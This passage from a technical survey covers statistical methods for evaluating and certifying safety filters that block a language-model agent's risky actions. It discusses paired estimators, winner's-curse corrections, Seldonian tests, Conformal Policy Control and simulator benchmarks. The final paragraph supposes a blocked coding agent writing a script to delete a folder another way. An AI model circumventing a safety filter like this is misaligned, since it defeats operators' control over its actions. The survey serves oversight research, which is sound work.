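| Other | 1.087 | 1.075 | −0.012 |

A log of 10,000 decisions contains, on average, 90 harms from actions that aren't risky. If a log contains 100, the estimate for A rises by 0.109 percentage points and the estimate for B by 0.108. Each error is about a third of the true gap between the filters, but the estimated gap changes by only 0.001 percentage points.

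Each filter's estimate has a standard error of about 0.11 points, but the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.018 points. The true gap of 0.31 points is 17 times that standard error. Two live tests of 10,000 runs each would have unrelated errors, so the difference would have a standard error of 0.19 points and the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors. Each live test would need about a million runs to match the precision of the shared log.

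Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, developed this approach for recommender systems. Their basic estimator covers single decisions. Written for two filters, it is

estimate of B − A = (1/N) Σ [w_B(s,a) − w_A(s,a)] · r

and its variance is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A,B)

where A and B stand for the two estimates. The covariance measures how far their errors move together. The difference is easier to estimate than B's own value if Var(A) is less than 2 Cov(A,B).

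This condition can fail even for a simple comparison. Without a filter, every weight is 1 and the harm rate is 3.9%. The estimated difference between filter A and no filter has a standard error of 0.13 points, more than the 0.11 for A alone. Using the same log for both estimates still helps, since two separate logs of 10,000 would give 0.22. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) describes the general pattern. It explains that where two policies agree, outcomes add noise but no information about the difference, so the variance of a good paired estimate depends on how far the policies diverge.

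### Subtracting a baseline

The weight differences average zero, because each filter's own weights average 1. The operator can therefore subtract any constant β from every outcome without changing the estimate on average:

estimate of B − A = (1/N) Σ [w_B − w_A] · (r − β)

Statisticians call β a control variate. Jeunen and Ustimenko derive the value that minimises the variance:

β* = E[(w_B − w_A)² r] / E[(w_B − w_A)²]

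The baseline β* is the average outcome, with each decision weighted by how strongly the two filters disagree about it. For the harm rates above, β* is 0.27 and reduces the standard error only from 0.018 to 0.015 points. It helps more when comparing usefulness. If tasks succeed after 90% of risky actions and 95% of others, B's success rate is 0.05 points below A's. The baseline cuts the standard error of that difference from 0.033 to 0.010 points, so the difference is 5 standard errors instead of 1.6. To avoid a small bias, the operator should estimate β on one part of the log and apply it to another.

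Jeunen and Ustimenko tested the estimators on simulated recommendations with 5, 10 or 15 possible actions and between 800 and 1.6 million logged decisions, repeating each test 1,000 times. The version with the optimal baseline had the smallest error, the narrowest confidence intervals and the best chance of detecting a real difference. In a second simulation, with continuous actions, the true difference between the two policies was only 0.005. The paired estimators could detect it, but comparing separate confidence intervals for the two policies never did, because the intervals overlapped in every setting.

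Part of that contrast comes from the test used for the separate estimates, which requires that their 95% intervals not overlap. This is unusually strict, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when a direct test of the difference would be significant.

They also ran two 14-day online experiments on a short-video platform with over 160 million monthly users. The first deployed a policy trained to maximise a cautious estimate of its own value, and the second deployed one trained to maximise a cautious estimate of its improvement over the existing system. The target metric rose by 0.04% to 0.27% in the first experiment and by 0.14% to 0.32% in the second. These ranges overlap, and the second experiment's larger sample (14.8 million users against 6.4 million) would narrow its range regardless of the estimator. The experiments tested how well the estimators work for training policies, so they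 are only indirect evidence that the estimators predict differences accurately.

### When the advantage disappears

The errors cancel only if the two filters give similar weights to the same logged runs. A resampling filter and a fallback filter may weight them differently, even with identical acceptance probabilities. In the earlier example where the agent chose the fallback once in 1,000 visits, that action had a weight of 80.2 with the fallback filter and 1.09 with resampling. Suppose the fallback causes harm 5% of the time, and risky and safe actions cause harm at the rates used above. With 10,000 logged visits, the standard error is 0.58 percentage points for the fallback filter's harm rate and 0.56 for the difference between the filters, so almost none of the error cancels. Two live tests of 10,000 runs each would estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.19 points, about a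 third as large.

Long runs also reduce the advantage, because small differences between the weights multiply. The next table compares filters A and B when they act at several steps of each run. As in the earlier comparison of averaging methods, the assumption is that 1% of runs end in harm, regardless of their weights.

| Filtered steps | Standard error of the difference, shared log of 10,000 runs | Two live tests of 10,000 runs |
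|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 points | 0.14 points |
| 50 | 0.20 points | 0.14 points |

At 50 steps, comparing filters on a shared log still cancels about two thirds of the error that separate logs would give, but a live comparison is more precise.

Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who chooses which actions to try in order to find the best policy. They found that learning only the differences between policies is enough for single decisions but not for problems with several steps. In their example, two policies behave identically at the first step and differ only in two states that the agent rarely reaches afterwards. Each policy is better in one of those states, so the experimenter has to learn which state comes up more often, and that depends on the first step,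 where the policies agree. If the agent reaches these states with a probability of around ε, this takes at least (1/ε) · ln(1/(2.4δ)) runs, where δ is the allowed chance of a wrong answer. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 210 runs.

Narang and colleagues show that it is almost enough to learn how one reference policy behaves and then estimate how the others deviate from it. The unfiltered agent can serve as the reference, since its logs already record how often it reaches each state.

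A paired estimate also isn't enough to judge whether either filter is acceptable. If the log contains unusually few harmful runs, both estimated harm rates will be too low, even though the difference between them may still be right.

### Why the best-looking filter is probably worse than it looks

Suppose an operator compares 20 filters that all have a true harm rate of 2%, using estimates with independent errors and a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average 1.72%. Each estimate is correct on average, but choosing the lowest favours filters whose harm rates were underestimated, a bias economists call the winner's curse.

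Shared logs reduce the effect because they make the errors similar. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.99, the lowest estimate averages 1.97%. Most of the original error remains, but it raises or lowers all 20 estimates together.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, distinguishes the error in the chosen option's estimate relative to that option's own true value from the error relative to the best option's true value. An operator who has to meet a ceiling on harm needs to know the chosen filter's own harm rate, even if another candidate was better.

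The simplest protection is to choose a filter using one part of the log and estimate its harm rate from the rest. The held-out runs played no part in the choice, so the choice doesn't bias the estimate. However, the estimate is less precise, because holding out half the log leaves only about half of the harmful runs to estimate from and raises the standard error by 41%. Runs from the same task or user should stay in the same half. The protection also works only once. If an operator dislikes the held-out result and tries another filter on the same runs, the choice can again favor a filter whose harm rate is underestimated by chance.

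Holding out data is not enough if the estimate relies on a fitted model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two used a model to fill in the outcomes of decisions nobody had made. It also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimates of employment gains of about 60%.

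Splitting the data removes errors due to chance, but two models fitted to separate halves can share a systematic error. Both may be too simple for the real world, or both may pull their predictions towards the average where data are sparse. A search for a good policy then favours policies that this error makes look better than they are. For example, if the agent rarely took a fallback action and both models predict too little harm from it, the operator will tend to pick a filter that uses it often. Bastani and colleagues found that importance weighting on held-out data and the doubly robust estimator both stay valid if the logging probabilities are known. Shared error should be a smaller problem for an operator choosing among five filters than for one tuning separate acceptance probabilities for thousands of situations, because there are fewer errors to exploit.

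### Testing many filters against one ceiling

An operator can also keep the whole log and use more conservative bounds. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error probability by the number of filters. With 20 filters and an overall error probability of 5%, each filter gets an upper bound that fails at most 0.25% of the time. All 20 bounds then hold at once with probability at least 95%, so the chosen filter's bound holds with at least that probability, however the operator chose the filter.

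Correcting for the number of candidate filters can widen a bound only slightly. In the one-step example, filter A's estimate of 1.63% has an upper bound of about 1.81% if it is the only candidate and 1.94% if it is one of 20. Bounds for rare harms can widen much more. The earlier gate that ended runs at the first rejection left 5 harmful runs in 1,000. Replay gives an exact count for such a gate, so the operator can use a Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. That bound is about 1.05% for a single gate and 1.5% for one of 20. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure to decide when a language model should answer. It tests 20 thresholds with corrected bounds, and the model abstains if none passes.

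Bonferroni gives a filter far behind the best one the same share of the error allowance as a close competitor. The zoom correction, from *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), gives such filters little of the allowance, since they are unlikely to win by luck, and divides most of it among the close competitors. When one candidate is far ahead, the result is almost an ordinary confidence interval. The method works however the errors depend on one another, which matters when candidates are evaluated on the same logs, and it gives tighter intervals if the operator knows how the errors are correlated.

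Another approach, Learn-Then-Test, assumes each filter is unsafe until a test rejects that assumption. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that, with a suitable correction for multiple testing, with high probability every setting that passes meets the limit. The operator can then pick the most useful filter that passed, and this choice needs no further correction.

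If the filters have a natural order, the operator may not need to divide the error allowance among them. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) describes fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds from most cautious to most permissive and approves only those before the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% because an unsafe filter can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) applies the same procedure to a safety monitor that passes some cases to a stronger model.

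Fixed-sequence testing that starts with the strictest filter can approve nothing, because unfiltered logs are least informative about the strictest filters. In the earlier 50-step example, with 10,000 logged runs and a harm rate of 1%, the upper bound is about 3.3% for a hard filter, 1.9% for a soft filter that accepts 20% of risky proposals, and 1.3% for one that accepts 50%. With a ceiling of 2%, the sequence would stop at the hard filter, although both soft filters would have passed. The operator should therefore use the filters' rules and the agent's action probabilities to find the strictest filter with manageable weights, and choose it as the starting point before looking at any outcomes.

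These corrections may sometimes be stricter than necessary. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports that selecting a pair of thresholds for a language model that judges answers controlled errors well in its experiments even without a correction. When harms are rare, however, a few lucky runs can change which filter looks best, so this result is weak grounds for skipping the correction.

### The Seldonian safety test

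Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turned held-out testing into a general design for learning algorithms. They named it Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of bad behaviour, g, which is zero or less when behaviour is acceptable. For a filter, g could be the harm rate minus the ceiling. The algorithm must then satisfy

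Pr(g(chosen solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the allowed probability of returning something unacceptable. For an operator choosing a filter, the procedure has five steps.

1. Set the ceiling and δ before looking at the results.
2. Split the logged runs into a selection set and a safety set.
3. Use the selection set to find the most useful filter that seems likely to pass the test.
4. Calculate an upper bound on that filter's harm rate from the safety set.
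5. Return the filter if the bound is below the ceiling. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the ceiling is 2%, δ is 5%, and each set contains 5,000 of the 10,000 decisions in the one-step example. If the estimates match the true rates, filter A passes with an upper bound of about 1.88%, while filter B fails with an upper bound of about 2.20%, even though its true harm rate of 1.94% is below the ceiling. B would need a safety set of roughly 85,000 decisions to have an even chance of passing. A good selection step would therefore choose A, even if B were a little more useful.

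Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this foresight to training language models. They deliberately inflate the bound used during selection, because trying many candidates on the same data leads the optimiser to overestimate the chance of passing the later safety test. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly trades off a policy's expected value against how clearly the later importance-weighted evaluation is likely to show an improvement.

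In Chittepu and colleagues' 30 trials with a small model and δ = 10%, every candidate passed the safety test and none was unsafe on a large held-out dataset. They also ran one trial at each of five safety thresholds. Their models met all five, while models from an earlier method without the safety test failed the two strictest. A learned model scored the harm in these trials, so the guarantee applies to actual harm only to the extent that those scores are accurate. The guarantee also concerns responses from the new model, so it avoids the problem of large importance weights.

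Thomas and colleagues' own reinforcement learning example is closer to the filter problem, because it uses data from an initial policy to test whether a new policy would cause more bad behaviour than the initial one. They applied this test to simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, where each run covered one day and the harm was dangerously low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

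Chittepu and colleagues compute the upper bound on the harm rate with Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. This assumption fails badly when harms are rare. If 0.1% of unfiltered runs are harmful, a safety set of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no harmful runs. The estimate, its standard deviation and the upper bound would then all be zero.

Hoeffding's inequality, which they mention as an alternative, avoids the assumption but depends on the largest possible weight. It would raise filter A's upper bound from 1.88% to 3.5%. For the 50-step soft filter, where a run can have a weight of 64.7, it would add 112 percentage points to the estimate, giving a useless upper bound above 100%.

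The 5% limits the chance that an unacceptable filter passes, but it doesn't mean that 95% of approved filters are acceptable. If an operator submitted 100 filters that were all just above the ceiling, each with fresh logs, about five would pass, and all five would be unacceptable.

Seldonian algorithms treat "No Solution Found" as a safe result because the user can go back to the previous system. An operator whose agent currently runs without a filter can't assume that going back is safe. The sensible responses are to require human approval of risky actions, collect more logs or try the filter in a small live test.

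### Conformal Policy Control

A Seldonian test can reject an unsafe policy but can't repair it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine two policies instead. One is a safe policy, π₀, whose average harm is known to be within a limit α. The other is an optimised policy, π₁, which may be more useful but is untested. The method caps how much more likely an action can be under the new policy than under the safe one:

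π_β(a|s) ∝ min(π₁(a|s), β · π₀(a|s))

The symbol ∝ means the right side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, a very large β gives the optimised policy, and values in between give a mixture of their behaviour.

The agent can follow this policy by rejection sampling. It draws an action from π₁ and accepts it with probability

f(s,a) = min(1, β · π₀(a|s) / π₁(a|s))

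and draws again after a rejection. This is a soft action filter of the reject-and-resample kind. When β is small, drawing from π₀ and accepting some of those proposals takes fewer attempts.

Choosing β is a selection problem. If the operator estimated the harm at every β and picked the largest that looked safe, the choice would favour estimates that were too low. Prinster and colleagues instead start with a β close to the safe policy and increase it in steps. At each step they reweight the safe policy's data and calculate

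adjusted harm = (Σ wᵢ lᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max)

where lᵢ is the recorded harm, B is the worst possible harm and w_max is the largest possible weight. The extra terms treat the next, unseen action as if it had the largest weight and the worst outcome. The search stops when the adjusted harm first exceeds α, and returns the previous β.

For example, suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 2% of the time and the optimised policy does so 40% of the time. Risky actions cause harm 30% of the time and other actions 1% of the time, so the harm rate is 1.6% for the safe policy and 12.6% for the optimised policy. The limit on the harm rate is 5%. The operator has a sample of 1,000 actions from the safe policy, in which harms occurred at the average rates.

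| β | Acceptance of risky actions | Share of risky actions | Estimated harm | Adjusted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.2% | 1.94% | 2.09% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 6.3% | 2.81% | 3.12% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 9.1% | 3.64% | 4.07% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 11.8% | 4.41% | 4.97% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 14.3% | 5.14% | 5.82% |

The search stops at 5 and returns 4, so the filter accepts a fifth of the optimised policy's risky proposals.

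The guarantee is that the average harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 5.95%. This is an average over possible calibration sets as well as situations, so an unlucky set can still lead to a filter with more harm than that. A Seldonian test limits how often this happens, at the price of being more cautious. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues have to approximate in practice, and situations that don't change after calibration.

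Their first experiment tested a related calibration method that sets a threshold on a fixed model's output. The method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below every target. The method also retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

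The other two experiments tested policy control itself. In one, a learning system chose which examples to add to its training data from datasets on robot arms, aircraft noise and healthcare use. An artificial rule made some examples off limits. The method kept violations at the target of 20% while the system's prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the uncontrolled version.

In the last experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of protein design, where many sequences are infeasible. Without control, the infeasible share rose above 80%. The method held it near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% limit would be far too loose for serious harms, so this result is mainly evidence that a filter can sometimes improve usefulness.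 In an additional test on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, the method also kept violations below its 40% target, while a standard method exceeded that target at all three settings tried.

Prinster and colleagues use logs from the safe policy, whereas the operator here has logs from the unrestricted one. Their search starts where the data are most informative, and the weights become more uneven as β rises. With unfiltered logs, the same search would start where the evidence is weakest, as fixed-sequence testing does. However, unfiltered logs contain more examples of harm. In the example above, 1,000 actions include about 120 harmful risky ones under the optimised policy and only 6 under the safe one.

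The operator also lacks a policy already known to be safe. Conformal Policy Control therefore fits a later stage better, when a strict filter is running and the operator wants to relax it. The strict filter has to be soft, meaning that it sometimes lets risky actions through. Otherwise its logs contain no evidence about what happens when a looser filter allows them.

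## Simulated tests where the true answer is known

Ordinary logs can't show whether a prediction was right, because they don't include the results of actions the agent didn't take. In a simulator, researchers can run one policy to collect logs, use the logs to predict the results of a second policy, then run the second policy in the same environment and measure the error. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) describes controlled tests of this kind as standard for validating off-policy methods.

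Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of such tests on 33 estimators in eight environments. The shortest were small graphs in which a run lasts 2 to 16 steps. The others were grid mazes (25 steps), versions of Mountain Car (250 steps) and Enduro, an Atari driving game (1,000 steps). The agent saw its exact position in some environments and only screen pixels in others. They took the average over 10,000 runs of the target policy as the true value. They divided each mean squared error by the square of the true value, so a score of 0.01 means the estimate was typically off by about 10%.

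Ten thousand runs are too few to give the true answer for rare harms. They estimate a 1% harm rate only to within about 10% of its value, and a 0.1% rate only to within about 32%.

### No estimator won everywhere

Voloshin and colleagues found that no estimator was best overall. In each test they noted which estimators came within 10% of the best one. The table gives their advice for four of the leading estimators. MAGIC, a method from Thomas and Brunskill, blends importance weights for the early part of a run with a value model for the rest.

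| Estimator | When to use it | Share of tests near the top |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | The value model or the state description is badly wrong | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | The environment is random and the policies differ greatly | 23.7% |
| State ratios | Runs are long and the policies are similar | 19.0% |
| Per-decision weighting, self-normalised | Runs are short and the policies are similar | 4.7% |

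An operator of a language-model agent usually has a poor summary of the state, which favors a hybrid such as MAGIC. But hybrids did worse than plain value models when the logging probabilities were badly estimated, and in many of the random environments. The advice to use a hybrid therefore applies best to operators who recorded the logging probabilities π.

In Enduro, no value-model method convincingly beat the plain average of the logged returns. For a filter, using that average means predicting that the filter will change nothing. That prediction is a much stronger baseline for filters than it was in these tests, because a filter that rarely fires doesn't change much. If a filter lowers the harm rate from 1.2% to 1.0%, the no-change prediction is off by only 20%, and many of the estimators above would probably be less accurate.

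Voloshin and colleagues started from short runs and similar policies, then either lengthened the runs or made the policies differ more at each step. Both changes had the same effect on the largest possible run weight, but the larger policy differences made the estimates about 100 times less accurate, compared with about 10 times for the longer runs. Researchers had often assumed that long runs are the main cause of bad estimates.

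This is encouraging for filters that fire rarely in long runs, but the gap may be smaller for filters than for the policies in that test. The second moment of the run weights determines the noise, and it can differ between two pairs of policies that have the same largest run weight. For a hard resampling filter with the same pass rate in every state, the second moment equals the largest run weight. Importance weighting should therefore do about equally well for two such filters with the same largest run weight.

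### Scoring the ranking as well as the error

Some later tests compare many policies at once. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses simulated walking and hopping robots from the public benchmark D4RL, with ten target policies of varying ability for each robot. It reports the error in the estimated values, their rank correlation with the true values, and the regret, which is how far the policy with the best estimate falls short of the truly best policy.

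Good scores on ranking and regret don't make an estimator safe to use for checking filters against a harm-rate ceiling. If two filters have true harm rates of 1% and 2% and an estimator gives 5% and 6%, its ranking is perfect and its regret is zero, but an operator with a ceiling of 3% would wrongly reject both.

One benchmark for generated text, OfflinePrompts, takes its contexts from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and scores the text with a simulator trained on real users' ratings. The "true" answer in such a test is a model's output, so an estimator can look accurate because it shares that model's mistakes.

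### Choosing an estimator without the true answer

An operator can't measure each estimator's error on the real problem, but can measure it on an imitation built from the log. In *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022) split a log of single decisions into two parts so that the first looks as if the target policy had produced it. The average outcome in the first part is treated as the true answer, and each estimator predicts it from the second part.

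Their rule moves a logged decision into the first part with probability ρ(s,a). The policy in that part is then

π(a|s) ρ(s,a) / Σ π(a′|s) ρ(s,a′)

which is the reject-and-resample formula with ρ in place of f. Udagawa and colleagues have to search for a good ρ, but for a resampling filter the operator can write one down. If every pass rate is at least 0.2, moving each decision with probability 0.2 · f/Z puts a fifth of the decisions from every state into the first part. Those decisions are a genuine sample of what the filter would let through. When 10% of proposals are risky and the filter accepts a fifth of them, risky actions make up 2.2% of the first part, the same as for the filtered agent. They make up 12% of the second part instead of 10%, so the imitation problem is slightly harder than the real one.

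This method works much less well for whole runs. Under the earlier 50-step soft filter, the largest run weight is 64.7, so only about one run in 65 can go into the first part. A log of 10,000 runs would therefore contribute about 155, of which only one or two would be harmful at a harm rate of 1%.

In *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning*, Felicioni, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2024) generated 250,000 synthetic single-decision problems with known answers and ran a set of estimators on each. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each estimator's error from 43 features. The features include the number of logged decisions, the variance of the rewards and several measures of how much the two policies differ. For a new log, the method picks the estimator with the lowest predicted error, without splitting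 the log.

They tested the automated method on data from a fashion retailer that had run two recommendation policies live, so the true answer was known. The estimator it chose had a mean squared error 79% above that of the best one available. For the estimator chosen by Udagawa and colleagues' older method, the figure was 454%, though it varied enormously between samples. This means the typical error was about a third higher than the best estimator's with the automated method, and more than twice the best estimator's with the older one. On 40 further problems made from eight classification datasets, the automated method had the lower regret in 37. It was also about ten times faster.

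These results cover single decisions only, and Felicioni and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens as the real problem differs more from the synthetic ones. Because f is known exactly, an operator could narrow that gap by simulating thousands of agents with different habits and harm rates, applying the actual filter to each, and seeing which estimator does best. For problems with many steps, research on choosing an estimator includes *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

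### Certifying a shield from logs

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses logs to build a shield rather than to predict the effects of one. It proves that, with high probability, every action the shield permits meets a safety threshold. The operator must supply lists of unsafe states and target states, and a map of which states can follow which.

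The method first estimates how often each action leads to each next state, with a margin of error. If the log contains N uses of an action in some state, the margin is

√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where δ is the error probability allowed for that one transition. For each action, the method then finds the worst case within those margins, which is the lowest probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. This calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if the result is above 1 − θ, where θ is the highest acceptable risk.

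Suppose there are 200 possible transitions and the operator accepts a 10% chance that at least one of the margins is wrong, so δ is 0.0005. An action led straight to an unsafe state in 2% of its logged uses, and otherwise to a state from which a careful agent always succeeds. With 1,000 logged uses, the margin is 6.4 percentage points and the worst-case risk is 8.4%. With 100 uses, the margin is 20.4 points and the worst-case risk is 22.4%. If θ is 20%, the shield permits the action with 1,000 logged uses but blocks it with 100, only because there is less data.

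Strict thresholds need very large logs. With θ at 1%, the same action would need more than 41,000 logged uses even if it had never gone wrong. If no action in a state qualifies, the method permits those closest to the threshold, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two algorithms that learn improved policies from logs. They tested the algorithms with and without it on randomly generated environments, a boat that does best near the edge of a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With small logs, the shielded algorithms generally did better both on average and in the ten worst repeats. In Pac-Man, the average of the ten worst shielded results was better than the overall unshielded average at every log size. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded versions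 mostly reached similar scores.

The evidence on safety itself is less direct. Only unsafe states had negative rewards, so a policy with a negative average score must sometimes reach one. Most of the shielded averages were positive, but a policy with a positive average may still reach unsafe states.

The certificate also doesn't predict the harm rate, because it assumes the safest possible behaviour after the current action and ignores risks the agent has already taken. Suppose every step of a 50-step task offers an action with a 1% chance of immediate harm and a perfectly safe alternative. A shield with θ at 20% permits the risky action every time, because the agent could always behave safely afterwards. An agent that takes it every time has a 39.5% chance of causing harm, about twice the threshold.

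The operator could also use these margins to predict the filtered agent's harm rate, by replacing the safest continuation with the filtered agent's own action probabilities and calculating the lowest and highest harm rates that the margins allow. The range would probably be wide for long tasks, since the uncertainty accumulates at every step. Galesloot and colleagues used a set-up close to the one needed to test this. As a starting point for learning, they made a shielded version of the logged policy that shares out the probability of blocked actions equally among the permitted ones. This is a hard fallback filter with a randomly chosen substitute. They measured the shielded policy's true performance, but didn't predict it from the logs in their experiments.

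### A learned simulator for language-model agents

Liu and colleagues built their learned simulator, which ranked language-model agents well in the comparison described earlier, from only 256 to 744 logged runs per task. The simulator compresses each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. A diffusion model uses the history and the agent's latest action to generate a plausible next observation, starting from random numbers and removing the noise in 50 steps. An adapter converts this into a form the agent can read, the agent chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats. A separate part of the model predicts the reward.

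The table shows how one agent's results on simulated household tasks changed as the researchers made more of its actions random. The rank correlation was 0.80.

| Share of random actions | True success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 78.9% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 76.7% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.8% |

The predicted success rates are in nearly the right order, but they are useless as rates because they were 30 to 78 percentage points too high across the tasks with published values. This is probably partly because the training data included extra copies of successful runs and each simulated run was scored by its highest predicted reward at any step. The predicted differences are wrong too. Making a quarter of the actions random cut the true success rate by 11 points and the predicted rate by 0.3, so a paired comparison of the kind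 described for filters wouldn't help.

The ranking was also unstable. In the household example, the rank correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across five random seeds, and the researchers computed the 0.80 from predictions averaged over those seeds. They found no consistent link between the simulator's prediction errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its estimates, so an operator couldn't use those errors to tell a good simulator from a bad one.

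The poor results of importance weighting in the same test are weak evidence against using it with filters. The agents that produced the logs always chose their most probable output, so the overlap condition failed. The weights were also approximate, because software replaced any command the environment would not accept with the closest acceptable one. Computing the exact probability of an executed command would require adding up the probabilities of every output that the software would have turned into it. An operator whose filter substitutes the nearest permitted action would have the same problem with a language model.

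In one of their logs, an agent already standing at a garbage can proposed going to it. That command was not on the permitted list, so the software substituted one that shared words with it, which sent the agent to a cabinet. The agent walked back at the next step and then finished the task. Replay would have missed this detour because it assumes that the rest of the run stays the same. The learned simulator can capture such detours because it includes the same software between the agent and the environment.

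### OTROPE

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, estimate how human raters would judge a new language model when the humans have only rated an older one. They have unrated responses from the new model, and several small language models that act as automatic judges. Their estimate is

average judge score on new responses + Σ wᵢ · (human score − judge score) on old responses

The second term corrects the judges' errors, as the weighted residuals do in the doubly robust estimator. The method uses weights that make the old responses resemble the new ones as closely as possible, rather than weights computed from action probabilities. To measure resemblance, it represents each response's content as a list of numbers and uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

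Xiang and colleagues tested this on two public collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They predicted how often people preferred the target model's response to another model's. The table gives the average error in percentage points over ten repeats. The "equal weights" column shows the error for prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judges' errors but gives every old response the same weight.

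| Target | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | Equal weights | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 26.3 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

OTROPE had the smallest error for every target, but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the standard deviation of its error across repeats was 7.7 points, far higher than for the other methods. A classifier provided rough estimates of the importance weights because the models' own probabilities were unavailable. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the representation of meaning with word counts, OTROPE was best or joint best in three of four Chatbot Arena tests.

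OTROPE needs responses from the target itself. For a single decision behind a filter, an operator can get these without executing any actions by restoring a logged state, drawing proposals from the agent and passing them through the filter. If the filter sends messages, the operator can add a refusal to the transcript and record what the agent proposes next. The judges would then estimate how harmful the proposals are, and the logged outcomes would be used to correct those estimates. Nobody appears to have tested OTROPE this way, and Xiang and colleagues leave interactions of more than one turn to future work.

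The assumption that similar responses lead to similar judge errors is also riskier for commands than for conversation, because a command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by one character from one that deletes the whole disk. Liu and colleagues similarly avoided a ready-made representation of meaning because two observations that differ only by a "not" can look almost the same but lead to very different results.

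### Testing predictions about filters directly

Few of the target policies in these tests involve filters. The targets are robots trained to different levels of skill, newer language models, or agents that sometimes act at random. The last group is closest to filtered agents, because sometimes acting at random is equivalent to having a soft fallback filter, as with Jiang and Li's mixtures. But Liu and colleagues' logs came from different models, so they weren't predicting how a filter would change the agent that produced the logs.

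A direct test would be easy to run in most of these environments. The researcher would log an agent, choose several acceptance rules, predict the harm rate and success rate under each, then run the agent with each filter on. Comparing the results with the predictions would show whether filters that rarely fire are as easy to evaluate as the mathematics suggests. In a grid maze, a million runs of each filtered agent would take little compute and would measure a harm rate of 0.1% to within about 3% of its value. Language-model agents take far more compute to run. Liu and colleagues used between 64 and 128 real runs to measure each policy's true success rate, and 72 for the household tasks. If an agent's true harm rate under a filter were 1%, there would be a 48% chance of seeing no harm in 72 runs.

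Blocking with a message is harder to simulate. The agent's policy depends only on its position in a typical maze test, and only on its position and velocity in Mountain Car, so after a block it proposes again with the same probabilities as before. These environments are therefore good for testing resampling but can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. A language-model agent in a learned simulator could read the refusal and try something else, but the simulator would have been trained on logs without refusals and would have to extrapolate the results of any workaround that the unfiltered agent had never needed.

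## Experiments with live agents

A filter that blocks an action and tells the agent so creates a situation that unfiltered logs never contain. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a folder and is told that it may not delete files outside the project. The refusal is now part of the agent's input, and the agent might respond by asking the user for permission, deleting fewer files, or writing a script that removes the same folder another way. None of these continuations has a finite importance weight, because the refusal that precedes them never appears in the logs.

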